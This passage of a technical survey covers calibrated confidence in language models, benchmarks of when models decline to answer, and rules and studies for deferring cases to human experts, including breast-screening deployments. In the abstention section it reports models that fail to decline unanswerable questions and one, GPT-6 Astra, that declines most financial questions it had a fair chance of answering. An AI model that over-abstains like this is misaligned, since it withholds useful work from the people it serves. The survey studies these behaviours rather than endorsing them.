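A model's internal state can also contain a useful signal that doesn't affect its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet the models often failed to decline the unsolvable ones.

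### Stated confidence, and why guessing pays

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. After this training, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.50, no better than chance. A model that always reported 100% confidence would have the same figures.

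A reward given only for correct answers encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. If an answer has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score on those nine has to train a model that guesses.

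They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.5 on average, while one with an 80% chance loses 1 point.

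### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward instead. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% confidence and only 0.40 by stating 100%.

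The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, an honest answer with 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Replacing the Brier score with the log score causes the same problem, even with the correctness term included. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The Brier score works with the correctness term because its penalty never exceeds 1.

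The researchers compared this method with several others, all based on the same small model. The training did not include the "other tasks", which are six sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, training task | AUROC, training task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
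| Stated, after training for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second language model trained as a classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Token probabilities were far too high but ranked the answers best on the training task, so temperature scaling might have made them usable there. The probe was well calibrated on the training task but ranked the answers only a little better than chance.

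The Brier reward lowered accuracy on the training task only slightly (62.1%, against 63.0% without it). Part of the improvement in calibration came from having the model analyze its own uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, the calibration error was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered more than the prompt.

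Calibration learned on one set of tasks carried over only in part. On the other tasks, training with the Brier reward roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error to 0.21, which was still seven times the error on the training task. A version trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

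These results come from one small model. The other tasks were ordinary question sets, which may well resemble the model's pretraining text, so the results don't show how stated confidence behaves on facts the model has never seen.

Later work keeps the same idea but changes the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the single right-or-wrong label with a target based on entropy.

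### Bayesian adapters

Training an ensemble of large language models from scratch costs too much for almost anyone, so researchers vary only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA.

A Bayesian adapter keeps a posterior over B and A, for example with a Laplace approximation, and averages the predictions over several draws. An ensemble of adapters trains several pairs from different random starts. Ten pairs at rank 8 add about 4% to the storage for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An epinet can also sit on top of a frozen language model. All the usual measures of disagreement work with any of these methods, but drawing new adapter weights means running the large model again.

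These methods represent uncertainty about the fine-tuning but not about the pretraining. Every draw uses the same pretrained weights W and so inherits the same factual errors and missing facts. In the reward-model experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles whose members shared pretraining worked less well than those whose members didn't, which is a reason to take this limitation seriously. An adapter posterior could plausibly show that 200 labeled medical notes are too few to settle how to classify the next one, but it is much less likely to reveal that the pretraining data contained nothing about the disease.

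### Do models decline when they should?

A question can be unanswerable even when its topic is familiar. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give their dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The topic is common, but the answer depends on the dog's weight, which more training data can't supply.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions leave out necessary information or contain a false premise, while others are subjective, have no known answer or concern recent events. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

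None of the 20 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, did well on most of the datasets. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining unanswerable ones. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped models both with and without the extra reasoning training.

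Some of this pattern persisted in 2026. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs, each with an image and an instruction for a robot, such as a request involving an object that wasn't there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, size made little difference to abstention, and more reasoning reduced it.

Two tests from late 2026 cover newer models. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They asked each question twice, once with the correct option and once with a wrong one in its place. *FinCutBench* includes a test on facts from January to September 2026, which runs past the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models first had to choose one of four options, and then could reply "I don't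 know" instead.

| Model | Arctic: abstained, correct option present | Arctic: abstained, correct option removed | Finance: accuracy when forced to choose | Finance: abstained when allowed | Finance: accuracy of the answers then given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
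| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained on the Arctic questions but abstained on 87.4% of the financial ones. The two tests differed in subject, wording and the amount of reasoning, and any of these may explain the gap. A model's abstention rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often it will abstain elsewhere.

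Wilcox and colleagues emphasize that removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. This result may be better than it looks, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding should abstain whether or not the correct option is present. The benchmark counts abstention as an error when the correct option is present. The published rates imply that when GPT-6 Astra answered questions with the correct option present, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's abstentions were evidently selective, but it still chose a wrong option in about a quarter of the trials that had no right one. Language models wrote and checked the questions, with no review by Arctic scientists, so some of the apparent errors may be due to faulty questions.

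On the financial facts, GPT-6 Astra was almost always right when it answered, but it answered fewer than 4% of the questions. When forced to choose, it got 53.8% right, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing, so it withheld many answers that had a fair chance of being correct. Whether this is too cautious depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the instructions didn't specify. Stating a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would have made the result easier to judge.

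A common way to train a language model to abstain is to collect the questions it gets wrong and fine-tune it to decline them. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that the resulting model may decline too often or still make things up. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a fixed reply, "I don't know", which a program can detect without needing a second model as judge.

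### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching files or changing a booking, and each action affects what it sees next. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers, although companies already use agents for complex work.

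Small errors in confidence matter more over many steps. If a task has 50 steps, each has a 99% chance of being right, and no mistake can be repaired, the whole task succeeds 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the confidence for each step, which few tests would detect, therefore becomes an error of 24 points for the task. These figures are too pessimistic for real agents, which can notice and fix some mistakes. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, and an agent's are not. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file may carry out every later step correctly, and with justified confidence, on the wrong account. Averaging the uncertainty over all the steps would hide any uncertainty about which file to open.

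Oh and colleagues name four open problems: choosing a measure of uncertainty, combining uncertainty from different sources, tracking how it changes during an interaction, and the lack of benchmarks that assess more than the final result. The sources include the model, the user and the tools, so an outdated search result can mislead an agent even when its own probabilities are well calibrated.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go further in a position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, arguing that the usual definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other and lose their meaning once a model can converse. If a user asks an agent to book a flight to Portland, more training data would not reveal whether the user means Oregon or Maine, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent could remove it by asking the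 user, which makes it look epistemic. The definitions in Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow for this by letting the boundary depend on what information the model can obtain, but in a conversation that boundary changes with every message.

They recommend research on detecting what a request leaves unspecified, asking follow-up questions to fill the gap, and expressing uncertainty in language instead of a single number. For the flight, "Do you mean Oregon or Maine?" is more useful than a confidence of 50% because it shows the user which information is missing.

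## When should a model defer to a person?

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's answer. Whether to defer depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much time and effort a referral would take. The basic rule for making this decision dates to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a referral costs 1, and the person is always right. If the model has a probability r of being wrong, acting on its answer costs 10r on average. Deferral is cheaper when

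10r > 1, or r > 10%

In general, the threshold is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. If the cost of a referral varies from case to case, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the threshold does too.

Some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the penalty is 50 for missing a disease, 5 for a false alarm and still 1 for a referral. If a patient has a probability p of being ill, the average penalty is 50p for answering "healthy" and 5(1 − p) for answering "ill". Referral has the lowest average penalty whenever p is between 2% and 80%. A model that is 95% sure a patient is healthy should therefore defer, because the probability of illness is 5%.

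Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case is on. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, so the model should answer if its top class has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Suppose an error costs 10 and a referral costs 1. If an overconfident network reports a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 20%, it keeps a case that costs 2 on average instead of referring it at a cost of 1.

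### When the person can be wrong too

If the person has a probability e of being wrong, deferral costs 1 + 10e, and the rule becomes

10r > 1 + 10e, or r > 10% + e

If the person is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold for deferring rises from 10% to 15%. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a penalty of this form, with one term for the expert's errors and one fixed term.

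The person's chance of error also varies from case to case. The table applies the rule to the cat-or-dog classifier, with made-up error rates.

| Photograph | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Badly blurred animal | 45% | 42% | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Airplane | 100% | 1% | 10 | 1.1 |

The model should handle the blurred photograph itself, despite its high uncertainty, because a person could hardly make out more in it. This is a practical reason to separate noise from ignorance. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) makes a similar distinction between ambiguity rejection, for inputs near a boundary between classes, and novelty rejection, for inputs far from the training data. Noise can still justify a referral if the person has information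 that the model lacks, such as a patient's history.

Deferring more cases to a person can make the combined results of the model and the person worse. If the person is wrong on 5% of every kind of case, sending them cases that the model gets wrong only 2% of the time adds errors as well as fees.

### Two failures under shift

Suppose a hospital's model handles 1,000 cases a day. It defers the 100 whose estimated chance of error is above the threshold, which is exactly as many as the team of doctors has time for. The model gets 2% of the other 900 wrong, which is 18 errors. If an error still costs 10 and a referral 1, and the doctors are always right, the daily cost is 180 for errors and 100 for referrals.

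Suppose a new scanner then changes the images, and the model's uncertainty rises so that 40% of cases exceed the threshold for deferral. The team receives 400 cases a day and can read 100, so after five days it has a backlog of 1,500 cases, or 15 days of work. The hospital could raise the threshold until only 100 cases a day exceed it, but the model would then answer 300 cases a day that should be deferred under the cost rule. If it gets a quarter of them wrong, those 75 errors cost 750, while referring all 300 cases would have cost 300.

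In the silent failure, the model still defers 10% of cases, but its error rate on the rest rises from 2% to 12%. It now makes 108 errors a day instead of 18, and the daily cost rises from 280 to 1,180. Sending every case to a doctor would cost only 1,000. The team's workload hasn't changed, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

A network that stays confident on the new images can fail without warning, and so can a system whose operators control the deferral rate directly. Ruggieri and Pugnana explain that the threshold is usually set at a percentile of the confidence scores on held-out data. If the engineer keeps that threshold fixed, the deferral rate can rise when confidence falls. If the engineer instead recomputes the percentile on each week's cases to avoid overloading the team, the rate stays at its target, such as 10%, even if accuracy falls.

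Signals that measure unfamiliarity are more likely to fail by deferring too many cases. In the driving simulator of Postels and colleagues, for example, whole scenes probably looked unfamiliar at dusk, including parts the network labeled correctly. Reviewers can notice this failure because their workload rises. If the model instead defers too few cases, detecting the problem requires someone to check a random sample of the ones it answered by itself. In a sample of 50, a reviewer would find one error on average before the shift and six after it.

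### Learning when to ask

The cost rule needs estimates of both the model's and the person's chance of error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one network to make the comparison directly. They add "ask the expert" to the list of classes, so a cat-or-dog classifier gets a third output. Each training example consists of an input, its correct label and the answer an expert gave. The loss is

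loss = −ln p(correct class) − (1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0) · ln p(ask the expert)

When the expert was wrong, the loss is the ordinary log score. When the expert was right, the network can lower the loss by raising the probability of either the correct class or deferring to the expert. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so raising one of these leaves less for the other.

Let η_k be the true probability of class k for an input and s the probability that the expert gets it right. Mozannar and Sontag show that the loss is lowest when

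p(class k) = η_k / (1 + s)

p(ask the expert) = s / (1 + s)

The network therefore defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the network's own best answer. If the best class has a probability of 0.7 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the outputs for that class and for deferring are 0.37 and 0.47, so the network defers. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, they are 0.44 and 0.38, so the network answers. This version has no penalty for deferring, but one is easy to add.

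Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also work better than training them separately. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. When a classifier that can draw only straight boundaries is trained separately, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Joint training allows it to leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one.

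However, the network learns when to ask from its training data, just as it learns what a dog looks like. It saw no airplanes in training, so nothing makes "ask the expert" the most probable output for one. The proof applies only to the best possible network on the training distribution. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) adds that these methods need a lot of expert-labeled data and depend closely on the particular experts they were trained with. It proposes a conformal method that needs no such training.

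### Deferral around a finished model

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they aren't allowed to modify. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC uses only the software's confidence score for an image to determine whether to use the software's answer or send the image to clinicians.

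The researchers fit the rule on a tuning set that records each case's score, true diagnosis and clinicians' opinion. They estimate how accurate the clinicians are compared with the software at each score. They smooth these estimates, because a small tuning set may contain very few patients with the disease, and the rule defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. The hospital can choose how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. With large tuning sets, a simple search for the best thresholds did about as well, but smoothing helped when there were fewer than 1,000 cases.

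Radiologists read the chest X-rays to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The table gives sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the method flags) and then specificity (the share of people without it whom the method clears).

| Task | Clinicians alone | Software alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, tuned for sensitivity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
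| UK mammograms, tuned for specificity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Chest X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Chest X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC matched or beat this process while cutting readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The US result in the table is less certain because the test set had only about 30 cancers.

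For two of the five tuberculosis systems, including the one in the last row, CoDoC did not significantly improve on the software alone. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave the method an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test set itself, with up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer, but there was still almost no improvement. These were the two most accurate systems, and their confidence scores evidently did not identify cases where the radiologists would have done better. A hospital can run the same check on its own data before it builds a deferral system.

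The researchers also tested one mammography system on women from a US screening center that it had not been trained on. The system alone did worse there than in the UK. After they refitted the deferral rule on local cases, CoDoC raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over a single human reader, or specificity by 3.2 points with a different setting, and halved the number of readings. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases.

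This is good evidence that deferral can adapt to a shift somebody has noticed, but it doesn't show that CoDoC would detect one. The rule depends only on the score, so it treats an image from a faulty scanner like any other image with the same score. All these results also come from applying the rule to past cases, with the clinicians' opinions already on record.

### Uncertainty or learned deferral?

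A model that defers when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold doesn't have to learn from an expert's record which cases are hard, so it might hold up better when the data shift. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this idea on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to recognize glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and only about 3% of the images showed it.

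They compared two learned methods with five kinds of uncertainty, all using the same type of 50-layer network. The one-stage method is related to Mozannar and Sontag's. The two-stage method first trains an ensemble, then trains a small network that takes the ensemble's outputs and uncertainty and either answers or defers. For the uncertainty methods that draw several predictions, they used the variance of ten predictions as the signal.

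The researchers measured how accuracy on the remaining images changed as each method deferred more. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and on eyes with glaucoma, because a model that always answers "healthy" would score 97% on plain accuracy. On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved at first, then got worse, one after deferring about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. Small changes in the cost setting also had a large effect on their deferral rates.

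The two-stage method had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Sending likely glaucoma cases to a doctor can make sense in a screening program, though a score computed only on the remaining images doesn't measure that benefit. But a hospital that expects to receive the model's probable mistakes would instead get mostly glaucoma images, including some the model would have classified correctly.

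As the models deferred more cases, accuracy rose for plain softmax confidence, the Bayesian network and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to weights recorded late in training, but fell steadily for dropout sampling. Most of the uncertainty methods' estimates were close to zero, and a tiny change in the threshold could make a model defer every case. For the Bayesian network, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

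Wundram and Baumgartner then corrupted the test images with five levels of blur and five of noise. Blur made little difference. Under noise, the two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate because it deferred images it would have classified correctly. With the one-stage method, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led to fewer deferrals. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as they should. SWAG did best overall and dropout sampling did worst.

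The dropout result applies to a limited version that used random switching only immediately before the output layer. In earlier tests by Ovadia and colleagues, last-layer dropout was also worse calibrated than full dropout.

The last test used photographs from a camera that had not contributed to the training data.

| Method | AUROC for glaucoma, original test set | Balanced accuracy, original test set | AUROC for glaucoma, new camera | Balanced accuracy, new camera |
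|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.810 | 0.735 | 0.411 | 0.444 |
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.532 | 0.508 |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.766 | 0.583 | 0.461 |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 0.674 | 0.606 | 0.541 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.575 | 0.552 |
| Learned deferral, one-stage | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| Learned deferral, two-stage | 0.818 | 0.711 | 0.569 | 0.496 |

Every model performed close to chance. The ensemble detected 4% of the glaucoma cases, and SWAG detected 71% but classified most healthy eyes as diseased. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 24 eyes with glaucoma and 117 without, so the ranking in the last two columns means little.

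The researchers concluded that testing deferral on these images would be meaningless, which is right if the goal is to rank a model's errors. But a hospital with a new camera would do best to defer nearly every image, and it would be useful to know whether any of the seven methods would have come close to doing that. The evidence in favor of SWAG therefore covers artificial noise and blur on one dataset, and the most realistic shift remains untested.

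### Limited teams and changing conditions

In 2022, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* listed limited human capacity and changing environments among the unsolved problems in learning to defer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses limited capacity with a method that assigns cases to particular people, taking into account the costs of errors and how many cases each person can handle. The tests used fraud alerts and a team of nine analysts, who were simulated because large datasets with several people's decisions on the same cases are rare and expensive to collect.

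Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system in a changing environment should switch between deferral policies instead of relying on one. Their two methods estimate epistemic uncertainty and use it to choose the policy. For example, a bank might let a learned policy assign familiar transactions and fall back on a more cautious one when fraudsters change tactics. In tests on fraud detection, both methods did better than existing ones and improved calibration, while allowing for limited capacity and few recorded human decisions.

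Switching policies is a sensible answer to the weakness that Wundram and Baumgartner found, since a learned policy works best on familiar cases. But switching works only if epistemic uncertainty rises when conditions change. In a silent failure, uncertainty doesn't rise, so the system would keep using the policy for familiar cases.

### Can asking for help be guaranteed to work?

A separate line of theory concerns agents that act repeatedly and can ask a mentor what to do. The question is whether such an agent can avoid disasters while asking for help less and less often.

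*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyzes an idealized Bayesian agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent assigns probabilities to possible models of the world and updates them as it observes more. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until they cover a share β of the total probability, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. It asks for help when the mentor would do sufficiently better according to a randomly drawn model, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

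They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it.

The proof relies on the list including, for any disaster, a model identical to the true one except that all rewards stop once the disaster happens. Observations made before the disaster cannot distinguish the two models. As long as the agent keeps this model, any plan that causes the disaster right away has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks.

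The chance that the agent causes the disaster is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the model in which rewards stop. If that prior is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The theorem also requires the true world to be on the agent's list. The calculation is feasible only for very simple lists, and Cohen and Hutter do not say how quickly the questions become rarer.

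Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use distance instead of Bayesian inference to decide when an agent should ask for help. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

Suppose the possible inputs are divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, only one of two actions is safe, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. If each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

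The guarantee therefore needs two further assumptions. The mentor's behavior must follow a pattern simple enough to learn if there were no catastrophes. Advice must also carry over to similar situations, so that using it a distance d away adds at most L · d to the risk, for some constant L. The algorithm takes the action proposed by an ordinary learning method if the mentor recommended that action for a nearby input, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. If L is 0.1 and the agent asks beyond a distance of 0.01, a mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk. With a suitable threshold, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

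In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents whose actions determine what they face next. They compare the agent's rewards with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that ruins its situation early doesn't count as successful just because it then does as well as it can. The agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero.

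Questions become rarer at a rate that depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 paper. The table shows these powers for a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which could make the actual bounds much larger.

| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
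|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

With 100 dimensions, an agent at the limit would ask the mentor on more than nine steps in ten. The agent starts with no data and learns only from the mentor's answers, which have to cover the whole space. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could considerably reduce the number of questions, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

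They also acknowledge that the agent must measure distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Feature collapse breaks this assumption, so the agent would mistake an unfamiliar input for a familiar one and act without asking.

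## Does deferral work with real people and deployed systems?

The mentor in those proofs is always available, but real deferral systems depend on busy people who make mistakes. Few of these systems measure epistemic uncertainty. Many use a simple threshold on a confidence score, or a check of image quality, to decide when a person takes over.

### Breast screening

In Germany's screening program, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests.

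In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed decision referral. A network gives each examination a suspicion score between 0 and 1, then classifies it as normal if the score is below a lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above an upper one. Examinations that score between the two thresholds go to a radiologist. Referral therefore depends only on the network's confidence, so an unfamiliar image with an extreme score would not be referred.

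They simulated this on past examinations from two sites that had contributed no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal results.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The network was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but more accurate on the examinations where it was confident. It correctly cleared 63% of all examinations. But the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, and counted only cancers that the original screening had found. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

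*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when 12 German sites used the system. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

The deployed version automates much less than the simulated one. It tags low-scoring examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist finds nothing suspicious in an examination that scored above the upper threshold, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look.

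After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the system and 38.3 without it. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody knows yet how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts they rejected.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the system. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. So the finding that recalls did not increase depends on the statistical model. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have harmed some of these women.

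The Swedish MASAI trial avoids the selection problem because it randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without the software. In the software group, the software's risk assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, and a 44.2% reduction in reading work.

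Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then looked at cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which are a better test of what the software might miss. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The difference could be due to chance, but a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. This is strong evidence that a simple score can direct radiologists' attention well when at least one radiologist still reads every examination.

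The thresholds may not carry over to new sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. In another British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer chose a separate threshold for each of two centers, using 10,000 cases from each.

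A quality check can also trigger the handover. In a field study published in 2020, Beede and colleagues found that an eye-screening system in Thailand burdened nurses and patients by rejecting poor photographs. Such a check measures the quality of the photograph, not doubt about the diagnosis, so a clinic with bad lighting could get many rejections even if its patients' eyes would be easy to diagnose.

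### How accurate are people on the cases they receive?

People's average accuracy is a poor predictor of their accuracy on deferred cases, which are usually harder. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this in an online experiment where participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred when an ensemble's averaged score fell between two thresholds, which happened for about 1% of photographs. On past data, individual volunteers had been 96.1% accurate across all photographs and the ensemble 97.2%.

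The researchers then showed 198 paid participants 80 deferred photographs each, half of which the ensemble had misclassified. For some photographs, they told participants that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. The table shows the participants' accuracy, which would be 50% if they guessed. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
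|---|---|---|
| Not told about the deferral | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

Telling people about the deferral helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Showing them the prediction hurt.

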